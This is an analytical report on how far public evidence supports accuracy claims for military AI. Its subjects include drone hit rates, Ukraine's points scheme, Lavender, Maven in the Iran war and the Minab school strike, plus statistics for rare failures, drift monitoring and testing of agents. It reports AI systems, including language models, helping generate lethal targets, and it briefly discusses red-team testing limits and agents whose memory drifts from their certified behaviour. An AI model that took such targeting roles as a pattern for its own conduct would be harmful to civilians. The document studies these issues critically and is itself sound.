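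The HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, has the widest gap between trial and combat results. Helsing says the drone had hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya, according to Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which relays an investigation by the German newspaper Die Welt, cites a Ukrainian document that recorded hits in 5 of 14 cases, or 36 per cent. A drone with a true hit rate of 95 per cent would almost never score that low by chance, so the conditions, the equipment or the counting method must have differed.

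The reported causes, mostly unrelated to Russian air defences, included unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets and controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. In an earlier front-line test, only 25 per cent of the drones launched, and three people told Bloomberg that the catapult was at fault. These are failures of the AI-enabled system as a whole and may be poor evidence of how well its vision model works, but they matter to a unit that needs a target destroyed. If that launch rate and the hit rate had applied to the same 100 drones, 25 would have taken off and 9 would have hit.

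Helsing denied that many drones failed at take-off, called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" and said it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). Kyiv Post reported that Germany's defence ministry said its management had not reviewed or approved the critical presentation that Bloomberg cited. The small sample casts doubt on both the 36 per cent figure, whose 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 13 to 65, and Helsing's description of the results as "encouraging".

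DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes two missions by an HX-2 drone crew near Pokrovsk. On the first, which a reporter watched, the motor failed to start at the first attempt. The drone then took off, but the crew had to abort the mission when the sky clouded over. On the next mission, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and kept the video. A public record built from such videos would omit the aborted flight.

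The unit's senior sergeant told DW that an earlier Helsing model, the HF-1, had also begun badly, but that it improved after feedback and has hit more than 50 per cent of its targets in the area. Helsing did not answer DW's question about the HX-2's current hit rate. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) has since reported that demand among Ukrainian units was growing in October. *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (Großwald, 2026) reports that Germany completed trials with live warheads in mid-November, although its firm orders so far cover only qualification. Demand is some evidence that crews find a weapon useful, but it does not show how often the weapon hits its target.

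### What the points scheme gets units to record

Ukraine may hold the largest video record of drone strikes in any war. Units confirmed 200,218 hits in June 2026, up from 105,798 in January, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). Ukrainian forces use the DELTA network to share information about the battlefield. It also stores the evidence for ePoints, a scheme that gives units points for hits. Units can spend these points on drones and other equipment.

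Each claim under Ukraine's points scheme needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In one case, the attack drone's video ended just before impact, and a surveillance drone then filmed the soldier's body. Analysts in Kyiv check the videos and distinguish between "hit" and "destroyed", according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. At the time of that report, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. The analysts work for a government fund rather than the units, so this evidence is better than the pilots' claims from Kosovo or the telephone calls behind Patriot's early record. But the fund answers to the ministry that launched the scheme, and no outside body appears to audit its decisions.

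Units earn points for hits and nothing for misses, so points alone don't show how often a unit's drones hit. If one unit scores 60 hits with 300 drones and another scores 50 with 100 against the same kind of target, the first earns more points, although its hit rate is 20 per cent and the second's is 50 per cent. Mission Control, a new module in DELTA, could supply the missing launch data. Since early 2026 it has replaced paper reports on missions and drone use. If crews log every launch and whether the AI was on, Ukraine could calculate hit rates for AI-guided and manual flights on the same front.

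The rise since January doesn't show that AI guidance has improved. The total includes strikes on people, vehicles, weapons and shelters, made with and without AI, as well as enemy drones shot down. According to Interfax-Ukraine, the scheme has also begun to reward new groups, including army aviation, snipers and the mobile teams that shoot down long-range drones. It is also unclear what is being counted. The ministry gives 820,000 engagement reports for a whole year, fewer than its monthly totals imply for the first half of 2026 alone, so a report is evidently not the same as a hit.

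Points also change what units attack. Officials raised the reward for killing a soldier from 2 points to 6, and later to 12. Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister, said that the higher reward "produced results", citing a record of more than 35,300 Russians killed or seriously wounded in March 2026. The reward probably redirected some drones. But Russian forces had also pulled their vehicles back and begun attacking in small groups on foot, as the head of the agency that devised the scheme told The Washington Post. This put more soldiers within reach. The higher reward also gave crews more reason to film and upload each attack. Comparing totals from before and after the change cannot separate these causes.

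One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. If so, one tank could be counted as several successful strikes. The HX-2's software cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed, according to the commander of the crew near Pokrovsk, so it would not prevent repeat strikes.

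Comparing guided with manual drones using the scheme's records would be especially risky. A confirmed kill with the TFL-1 module earns an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias of equipment, and a drone with the module costs 18,500 hryvnias, according to Scroll.media. Crews may therefore save guided drones for easy targets, or report that the guidance was on when the pilot steered all the way. The records are also biased against guided drones, because AI guidance matters most under heavy jamming, where hits are hardest to confirm. Jamming cuts the attack drone's video and may keep a surveillance drone away.

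### Combat video as training data

The same recordings help train new models. On 12 March 2026 Ukraine announced that allies could use its battlefield data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* quotes Fedorov describing "millions of annotated images" from tens of thousands of combat flights. CEPA reports that the images and videos show vehicles, drones, infantry and other targets, each tagged by type.

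A defence ministry official told UNITED24 Media that developers send their training and validation code to a secure platform, where the training takes place, and cannot copy the footage.

This arrangement could be as useful for judging models as for training them. The ministry could set aside footage from some flights that no developer may train on, then run every company's model on it. Every test would include the same mud, smoke and camouflage, and the ministry could publish a ranking without releasing any footage. The scores would still have the limits of a replay and would leave out any tank that the annotators could not see. The size of the collection does not show that models trained on it work well.

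### Lavender's 90 per cent

The best-known accuracy figure from Gaza is for Lavender, which reportedly marked people as suspected militants. The figure comes from an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Conversation notes that the Guardian's report on Lavender relied on the same six people, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

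Intelligence staff "manually" checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, according to the investigation's text as iSideWith reproduces it. They found that the system was 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war.

A random sample is the right method, and several hundred cases are enough to keep the sampling error small. With 300 cases, a result of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The checking is more doubtful, because the public account does not explain what evidence the staff used or whether they had already seen Lavender's classification. If they used the same phone records and contacts that had led the system to mark someone, they may have repeated its mistakes, and the result would then show how often staff agreed with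 Lavender, not how often it was correct.

The figure also describes precision, not recall. It means that about one in ten people marked had no affiliation with a militant group by the checkers' own standard. Affiliation is broader than taking part in the fighting, so the share of marked people whom the army could lawfully attack may have been well below 90 per cent. The investigation reports that the system occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

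Later checks could hardly have corrected these errors. In the passage in Longreads (2024), one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male. Another officer, quoted by Common Dreams, said that the early checks had been more thorough. Checking that targets are male removes women marked by mistake but leaves every wrongly marked man on the list. The 90 per cent figure also does not cover the strike itself. The army often attacked people in their homes, so it could identify a man correctly and still bomb a house he had left, or kill his family with him.

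In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The statement contradicts the officers' account of how the army used the lists, but it gives no error rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems. The 90 per cent figure therefore comes from an unconfirmed account of an internal check, and it is not known how that check determined whether an identification was correct.

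### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

American officials have published more numbers about AI in the 2026 war against Iran than in any earlier conflict, but nearly all of them measure activity. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Operation Epic Fury used the Maven Smart System in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day), according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

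The number shows that Maven was part of a very large campaign, but not what the AI contributed to each strike. A model may have found the target in a satellite image, ranked a target that analysts had listed years before, or drafted a summary that nobody used. Maven may also have only transmitted the order, as any command network would. Al-Monitor (2026) writes that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role, and reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance.

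More than one AI product has been credited with a role in the Iran campaign. Kane and Chaudhry write that Claude helped to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon has also credited Grok with helping to deliver 2,000 strikes in 96 hours. Some of these may be the same strikes, so the figures cannot be added up to measure AI's share of the campaign.

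Kane and Chaudhry also find that the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much besides AI had changed since 2003, so this comparison, like the staffing figures from Scarlet Dragon, can't isolate the effect of AI. A faster pace can also lead to more mistakes even when the error rate falls. If better software cuts the share of wrong targets from 2 to 1 per cent, but the staff go from 300 targets a day to 1,000, the number of wrong targets rises from 6 to 10 a day.

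The usage figures are even less direct evidence of performance. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use of Maven rose month on month by 38 per cent on unclassified networks and 89 per cent on classified ones. Peak daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, rose by 4,425 per cent, and at one point reached about 20 billion a day. Token use can rise because staff find a tool helpful or because they have to ask the same question several times. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the activity had produced.

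Claims about time saved are more concrete. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the war. One takes about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements, which used to occupy four or five people for hours. The published account gives times but no error rates. The command could easily calculate an error rate, because it knows which aircraft were late and can compare its records with the summary.

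Some officials are less impressed. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in US Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated intelligence analysis had been repeatedly overpromised and "doesn't exist today", but that automated target recognition had "really earned its place", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*. He based his praise on how much work the software saves analysts, not on a published count of its mistakes. Still, his praise is more believable because he also said what does not work.

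### The aircraft that AI is said to have saved

Lieutenant General Michael Conley claimed both that an AI tool was faster than people and that it had "saved a lot of aircraft." Highly classified intelligence about threats has to be converted to a lower classification before most crews may see it. Seck reports that Conley told senators people had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get this intelligence into a cockpit or a drone's control station, while the AI tool did it in two or three seconds.

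The gain in speed is plausible and would be easy to verify from timestamps. It could matter a great deal, since an aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes. But speed is useful only if the message is right. A message produced in three seconds could still send a crew towards danger if it leaves out a missile battery or puts one in the wrong valley.

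Conley said that "we have data" on the aircraft saved, but the Air Force has not published it. By the time he spoke, Iranian fire had brought down at least an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack aircraft, though those losses don't disprove his claim. His command had used the tool since the first day of the war, so there is no earlier period without it for comparison.

Analysts could still get useful evidence from a log by checking, for each warning, whether the threat was there, whether the crew changed course after the warning, and where the aircraft would have been 20 minutes later on its old course. Warnings that turned an aircraft away from a confirmed, active missile battery would support the claim, unless the crew already knew about the threat.

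### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said that an investigation still under way had found the United States responsible. The building had once been part of a military complex, and Breaking Defense reports that out-of-date intelligence apparently led to the strike.

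None of this establishes what AI did. IBTimes UK reports that independent experts argue automated targeting systems contributed, together with people's failure to verify current information. A model may have taken the building from an old database and moved it up the target list, or examined a recent image and failed to recognise a school. But analysts may also have entered the target years earlier and approved it without a model, in which case the same mistake could have happened before AI existed.

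To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to know who or what first listed the building, when each entry changed, what Maven displayed on the day of the strike, and what the people who approved it checked. If the old entry alone caused the error, the remedy is to update the database. If a model ranked the building highly because it could not account for the entry's age, the model or its inputs need to change too.

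The case also shows that people assign credit inconsistently. Attributing all 13,000 targets to Maven means attributing the school to it as well. If old intelligence alone is blamed for the school, it is fair to ask how many successful strikes also depended on ordinary intelligence work. Judging Maven's role in the successful strikes requires the same records as judging its role in the school strike.

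### How secrecy, sales and selection shape the record

Armed forces have more reason to hide failures than successes. An enemy who knows when a model fails can create those conditions, whereas successes reassure allies and legislators. Public knowledge of Maven therefore depends largely on what insiders choose to release. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on demonstrations by government and industry, interviews in Katrina Manson's book and press reports about the war.

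Helsing and The Fourth Law want to sell their products and make the most favourable claims about them, but they also have the best access to the data, so an outsider can neither ignore their figures nor rely on them. Ukraine has an interest too, because it hopes to exchange its drone expertise for military support. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the country's battlefield data as strategic leverage. Critics can be just as selective. Unnamed officers and leaked presentations may reveal what officials conceal, but readers can't tell which documents were held back.

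Selective reporting can produce an impressive figure even when every result is honest. Suppose ten units each make 20 strikes with a module whose true hit rate is 50 per cent. By luck, the best unit will on average hit about 67 per cent of the time. If the press reports only that unit's result, the report may be accurate but will still make the module look much better than it is. Reporting only the worst unit's result would make it look worse than it is. Publishing all ten results would avoid both problems.

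Success rates also depend on when they are measured. Ukraine's long-range FP-1 drone seems to have surprised Russian air defences when it appeared in late 2024, but its effectiveness then declined steeply over a long period before showing signs of recovery, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. An accurate success rate from the drone's first months would soon have been out of date.

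The table rates each claim on the public evidence. None is rated "strong", which would require a known denominator, an independent check of outcomes and, for any claimed improvement, a fair comparison.

| Claim | Basis | Main gap | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance raises drone hit rates from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent | Interviews by CSIS | Number of flights, comparable missions | Weak |
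| TFL-1 hit in all 10 trial launches and about half of 20 combat strikes | Trial data and one pilot's account | Confirmation of the hits, rate without the module | Moderate that combat was harder, weak for the exact rates |
| TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times more effective | Its maker | Any published data | Weak |
| The HX-2 hits close to 100 per cent of the time in military tests | Its maker | Number of flights, conditions | Weak |
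| The HX-2 hit in 5 of 14 cases in Ukraine | A Ukrainian document, reported by Die Welt | How the cases were chosen, later flights | Moderate for early problems, weak for current performance |
| Ukrainian units hit 200,218 targets in June 2026 | Videos checked by a government fund | Launches, double counting, outside audit | Moderate for volume, none for AI accuracy |
| Lavender was 90 per cent accurate | Unnamed officers' account of an internal sample | Ground truth, official confirmation | Weak |
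| Forces using Maven struck 13,000 targets in Iran | Official count | What AI contributed, how many targets were correct | Moderate for volume, none for correctness |
| An AI tool cut the delivery of threat warnings to seconds | A general's testimony | Published timestamps, error rate | Moderate for speed, none for correctness |
| The same tool saved many aircraft | The same testimony | The data, a comparison without the tool | Weak |
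| AI caused the strike on the school in Minab | Experts' inference | The target's history | Not established |

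## How much field data is enough, and how long does it stay valid?

The amount of data a force needs depends mainly on how rare the failure is. A few hundred missions may show how often the hypothetical drone finds a tank, but not how often its model marks an ambulance as a rocket launcher. Data also become less useful over time because the software, the enemy and the places where units use the software all change.

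### Rare failures

Suppose the drone's model examines a civilian vehicle, which counts as one use, and a failure means marking that vehicle as a rocket launcher. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 independent uses without a failure would be about 5 per cent:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A record of no failures in 300 uses supports a failure rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit comes from a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of uses when there are no failures. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the force needs about 30,000 uses without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

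It is easy to overrate a short record with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from language models. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 313 prompts will find no harmful answers 73 per cent of the time. Even the largest test it reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, could support only the claim that the rate was below 0.14 per cent.

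Some military errors are rarer than that and still kill people. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. To rule out such a rate before the war, the US Army would have needed about 60,000 sorties without a mistake, about one and a half times as many as coalition aircraft flew in the whole war.

The rule also holds only if every failure is noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked when they report no harmful events. If the drone's unit discovers only half of the model's failures, finding none in 300 uses supports an upper limit of about 2 per cent on the failure rate, instead of 1 per cent.

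A failure rate of "0 per cent" means little without the number of uses. It may not even mean zero failures, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out, because 4 failures in 1,000 uses also round to 0 per cent. The paper also found that the counts in results published by AI companies were not comparable. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply be used in the rule of three, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent.

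### Thirty uses on one sortie

In field data, uses of a model on the same sortie are not independent tests, because they share the light, terrain, camera and crew. If low sun makes the model mistake the ladder on one van for a launch rail, it will probably make the same mistake with the next van.

Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation. It is 0 if uses on the same sortie are no more alike than uses on different sorties, and 1 if every use on a sortie has the same result. Suppose the drone examines 30 civilian vehicles per sortie, and the correlation is 0.2. Over 100 sorties, the 3,000 uses carry about as much information as 440 independent ones:

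1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2 = 6.8

3,000 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 440

If none of the 3,000 uses fails, the record supports a failure rate below about 0.7 per cent. An analyst who treated the uses as independent would report a limit of 0.1 per cent. To match the evidence from 30,000 independent uses, the unit would have to fly about 6,800 sorties.

Making sorties longer adds little information. At a within-sortie correlation of 0.2, 30 uses in one sortie are equivalent to 4.4 independent uses, and no sortie can exceed the equivalent of 5, however many vehicles it passes. Spreading the same 3,000 uses over 1,000 sorties would make them equivalent to about 2,140 independent uses.

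Sorties may also resemble one another, for instance if the unit flew them all in one valley in one dry week. A record without failures can't show how strongly failures cluster, so the analyst has to estimate the clustering from tests or from an earlier version that did fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe clustering by the chance that a use fails if the one just before it failed. Estimating that chance requires a log that keeps the uses in order.

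Under some assumptions, a failure-free record can become less convincing as it gets very long. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to intervene in a driverless car's plans. They calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify that the software failed less than once in 100 decisions. When they allowed for doubt about independence, this confidence rose with the first failure-free decisions but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean only that the car stayed in easy conditions. This is a worst-case calculation, so it probably exaggerates the danger for most real records. Still, a failure-free record from varied conditions is worth more than an equally long one from a single quiet sector.

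Salako and Muhammad also show why the log should distinguish false alarms from misses. The distinction made no difference to their results when there were no failures. After a single failure, however, an assessor who ignored its type could conclude that a modest number of further uses without failure would restore confidence, when under the full calculation it would take several orders of magnitude more, or no number would be enough.

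### What driverless cars make possible

Driverless cars have produced far more evidence about rare failures than any military AI, but still too little to assess the rarest ones. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give one fatal event per 10 billion miles as a likely safety target. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive 30 billion miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars meet that target. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven just over 20 million miles at the time.

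Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, according to a Fortune report of November 2026. Even if nobody had died, that distance would be enough to show only that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for American drivers. Crashes that injure people are much more common, so the same mileage supports a useful comparison. In its own analysis, Waymo found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

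A company can compare its self-driving cars with human drivers because it knows how far its cars drove, a crash usually leaves damage that somebody reports, and records of ordinary drivers supply a benchmark. An armed force could log every launch and every use of a system, which would be the equivalent of mileage, but it would still lack the error reports and the benchmark. Nobody reports a tank that a drone missed, and no archive shows how often crews without AI mistook vans for launchers in the same terrain. An enemy also tries to make the system fail, which other road users rarely do to a car.

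Carmakers also record how often a human driver takes over, a measure that armed forces could easily copy and misread. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning but not as a basis for safety claims. Drone operators might likewise reject fewer of a model's marks each month because the model is improving, or because they have stopped checking.

### When an update restarts the count

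The rule of three assumes that every use has the same chance of failure. Salako and Muhammad therefore apply their results only to the period between significant software updates or changes of environment. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, developers changed the software in 90-day cycles. To collect 30,000 independent uses of one version in that time, a unit would need about 330 a day. Few units could do that, so a force that updates its models this often will usually have to choose between accepting a higher upper limit on the failure rate and carrying over some evidence from earlier versions.

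Earlier results are easiest to carry over when the update doesn't change the part of the system they measured. If developers redesign the operator's screen, the model's recall on stored video does not change, although the crew's performance may. To find out what an update affects, the force has to know what each result depended on. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes storing each piece of evidence with its version number and a list of the inputs behind it, including their versions. If the drone gets new camera software, a computer could then flag every result that relied on the old version and any analysis that used one of those results.

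A separate safety device can also keep some field data valid when the learning software changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple subsystem, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, may keep the overall failure rate roughly constant through such changes. The drone might have a conventional program that blocks marks inside hospital grounds, and that program's record would remain valid after the model is retrained. But the argument is only a first approximation, because the retrained model may make different mistakes, including some outside the hospital grounds.

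A more direct check is to replay the stored inputs through the new model. Suppose the old model never marked a civilian vehicle as a launcher in 3,000 stored uses, and the new model gives a different output in 60 of them. If analysts find no such error among those 60, the new model made none in all 3,000. Replay is much quicker than collecting 3,000 new uses, but it tests only the conditions in the recordings, and the result is valid only if developers did not train the new model on them.

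A move to a new place or season raises a similar question even if the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a driverless car that has operated safely in a city in autumn and winter and is about to operate there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of the winter's driving and 9 per cent of the summer's, so they assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous.

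Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. When the car also had 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the winter record raised confidence from 84 to 90 per cent that it failed less than once in 1,000 scenarios. More winter data would have little effect, because the remaining doubt is about whether winter resembles summer. The ratio of roughly eight to one is specific to this example and its assumptions, including a move to easier conditions. A drone that did well in July and moves to the front in January would face harder conditions, so the central assumption would fail. They leave software updates to future work.

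### Combining a test with field results

An analyst who has both test and field data will usually want to use both. Suppose the drone found its target in 45 of 50 trials (90 per cent) in an operational test and in 300 of 400 missions (75 per cent) in the field.

Bayesian statistics combines such data with a starting assumption, called a prior. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the outset. It has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data:

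Test alone: (45 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) = 88 per cent

Test and field: (345 + 1) ÷ (450 + 2) = 77 per cent

Full pooling gives the field record eight times the influence of the test, although the test had better ground truth. The analyst can instead discount the field data. At a weight of one fifth, the 400 missions count as 80, with 60 successes:

(45 + 60 + 1) ÷ (50 + 80 + 2) = 80 per cent

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), written for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a similar approach, in which results from one stage of testing become the prior for the next and analysts give them less weight if the system or its environment has changed. The researchers compared several ways of combining developmental and operational test data on the reliability of Stryker armoured vehicles.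 They found that combining the data helped, but defensible results depended on careful, justifiable assumptions.

The weight given to field data is one of those assumptions, and it can decide whether the drone passes. If the drone has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, it just passes at a weight of one fifth but fails at one half, where the estimate is 78 per cent. The analyst should therefore choose and publish the weight before seeing the field results, and show how the answer changes with other weights.

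Discounting the field data is reasonable if they are less informative than they look, for example because the 400 missions were so alike that they provide only as much information as 80 independent ones. But discounting does not remove bias. Suppose another 100 drones failed and left no log. The true success rate in the field would then be 300 of 500, or 60 per cent. Full pooling gives an estimate of 77 per cent, a weight of one fifth gives 80, and dropping the field data gives 88, so in this case giving the field data less weight moves the estimate further from the true rate.

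More data of the same kind would not correct the bias. If both records were ten times as long, with the same success rates, the discounted estimate would be 81 per cent, and its margin of error would shrink from about 7 percentage points to 2, but it would still be wrong by about 20 points. The analyst has to correct the cause of the bias, here by finding out what happened to the missing drones, before deciding how much weight to give the record.

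### Monitoring for drift

A combined estimate describes the period in which units collected the data. To learn whether it still applies, the force can monitor the system for drift. Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, listed this among the Pentagon test office's concerns. For the drone, monitoring could work like this:

1. Engineers save a reference from a period when somebody had checked the model's performance. It includes the brightness of the images, the share of frames with snow, the number of marks per hour and the average confidence score.
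2. Each day, software compares the new data with the reference.
3. If a difference exceeds a limit set in advance, the software raises an alarm.
4. An engineer looks for the cause, which might be snow, a dirty lens, a new area or a change in the enemy's behaviour.
5. Analysts check a random sample of recent outputs against ground truth, where they can get it, and compare the result with the earlier performance.
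6. The unit keeps the model, limits its use, or asks for a new version.

Changed inputs and worse performance don't always occur together. After the first snowfall, the images look very different, but the model may find vehicles just as well because their hot engines stand out in thermal images. With lifelike decoys, the images may stay within all the usual limits while precision drops sharply.

A unit that watched only the inputs would raise an alarm when they changed harmlessly, and would miss a drop in performance that came without a visible change in inputs. It should also check some outputs when there has been no alarm. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in precision from 80 to 70 per cent, analysts need to check about 140 marks, and they need many more to detect a smaller fall.

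The more quantities the software monitors, the more often it will raise a false alarm. If it monitors 20 independent quantities, and each exceeds its limit by chance on 1 day in 100, there will be at least one false alarm on 18 per cent of days, or about five days a month. Crews may soon ignore the monitor. Limits that each quantity exceeds by chance on only 1 day in 1,000 would reduce this to about 2 per cent of days, but the monitor would react later to real changes. With millions of frames, even a trivial change in brightness can be statistically significant, so the limits should depend on how large a change must be to affect performance.

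Engineers can also reduce false alarms by updating the reference with recent data, but this may hide a slow decline. If recall falls by 1 percentage point a week and the monitor compares each week with the one before, the measured drop will never reach a 5-point alarm limit. After 20 weeks, the model will have lost 20 points without an alarm. A second comparison with the original, fixed reference would catch this.

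Enemies are a harder problem than weather because they adapt to the system. An enemy who loses tanks to a drone will look for a way to hide them, and if one pattern of netting works, every unit may soon use it. Thirty thousand earlier uses are then weak evidence about the next one, since the rule of three applies only if the next use is drawn from the same conditions as the earlier ones. Ukraine's FP-1 drone became much less effective after its first appearance, probably because the enemy adapted in this way.

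An enemy who knows the monitor's limits can introduce new camouflage slowly enough to stay within them. The enemy could also trigger alarms on purpose so that the unit switches off a model that still works. Armed forces should therefore keep the limits secret and treat evidence of how a model performs against an active opponent as valid only for a short time, even when the monitor shows nothing unusual.

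### Agents that change without an update

Drift monitoring usually assumes that software stays the same between updates. That assumption is less safe for language-model agents, which can remember earlier work and choose which tools to use. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Department promised rigorous testing throughout development and fielding.

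Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what such testing could establish. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions on which the practices rest. They conclude that the properties of agents weaken all eight. Four of the assumptions are particularly vulnerable when agents keep memory and choose tools:

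| What testers usually assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|
| They can specify the inputs when they design the test | Choose during the mission which sensors and databases to query |
| The connected systems and tools stay as certified | Use tools or other agents added after fielding |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | Build each step on the one before and carry memory into the next run |
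| Results remain valid until somebody declares a change | Behave differently because its memory has changed |

In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. Suppose radar loses a ship, and the agent infers that it has turned north. When the next watch takes over, the agent passes on this inference along with real observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The inference may also influence which sensors the agent consults next. The software version hasn't changed since it passed the test, so the usual procedure doesn't prompt a retest. Engineers could freeze the agent's memory, but then it could no longer keep the picture up to date, which is what the navy bought it to do.

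Tests are also harder to interpret when the agent chooses its own sources. Suppose testers jam one radar to see how well the agent copes, and the agent starts consulting a satellite feed it had ignored. If its picture of the situation improves, the testers can't attribute the improvement simply to how the agent handles jamming, because the jamming also changed the information it received.

Some evidence about an agent can therefore be gathered only once it is in service. Testers can give it an invented memory, but they can't reproduce what it will have retained after three weeks of a particular campaign, or test it with tools that don't exist yet. Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field an agent has to be kept under review, with monitoring and renewed checks after it enters service.

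One check is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified and periodically run it on a sample of inputs from live missions, so that engineers can compare its behaviour with the fielded agent's. They have to run each case several times, because an agent may give different answers to the same request. If two runs of the frozen copy recommend the same course of action 85 per cent of the time, and the fielded agent agrees with the copy 83 per cent of the time, the fielded agent's memory has probably made little difference. Agreement of 50 per cent would show a clear change, but not necessarily for the worse, since the agent may have learned something true about the enemy.

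An agent's log can also make the sample look larger than it is. If an agent makes 30 calls to other programs on each of 100 missions, the log contains 3,000 calls. But an early mistake can affect every later step in a mission, so the sample size for a claim about whole missions is 100.

Richard and colleagues base their conclusions on how agents work and how published tests are designed. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists, but they did not test an agent themselves, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Their argument that memory can make a test result out of date is convincing without an experiment, but how quickly this happens has to be measured. They list how much change should trigger a new test as one of the main unresolved questions.

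### Evidence with expiry conditions

When nobody can produce the missing evidence, Richard and colleagues propose managing the remaining uncertainty through expiry conditions and making someone responsible for it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly proposes that reliability claims for civilian services specify the version and conditions they cover, and the changes that would require a new assessment. For a language model, the version includes the model itself, its instructions, its filters and the documents it can retrieve.

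The paper distinguishes changes to the system from changes in how people use it and in the standard for a correct answer, because each can invalidate a different part of the evidence. For the drone, the conditions might look like this:

| Event | Evidence that expires | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | Precision and recall | Replay on unused recordings, then a new field sample |
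| Each operator gets six drones instead of one | Results for the crew and model together | A trial with the new workload |
| The unit moves to a snowy region | Overall success rate | Checks on snowy images, then a new weighted average |
| Commanders change the definition of a military vehicle | Precision and recall | New labels for the stored images |
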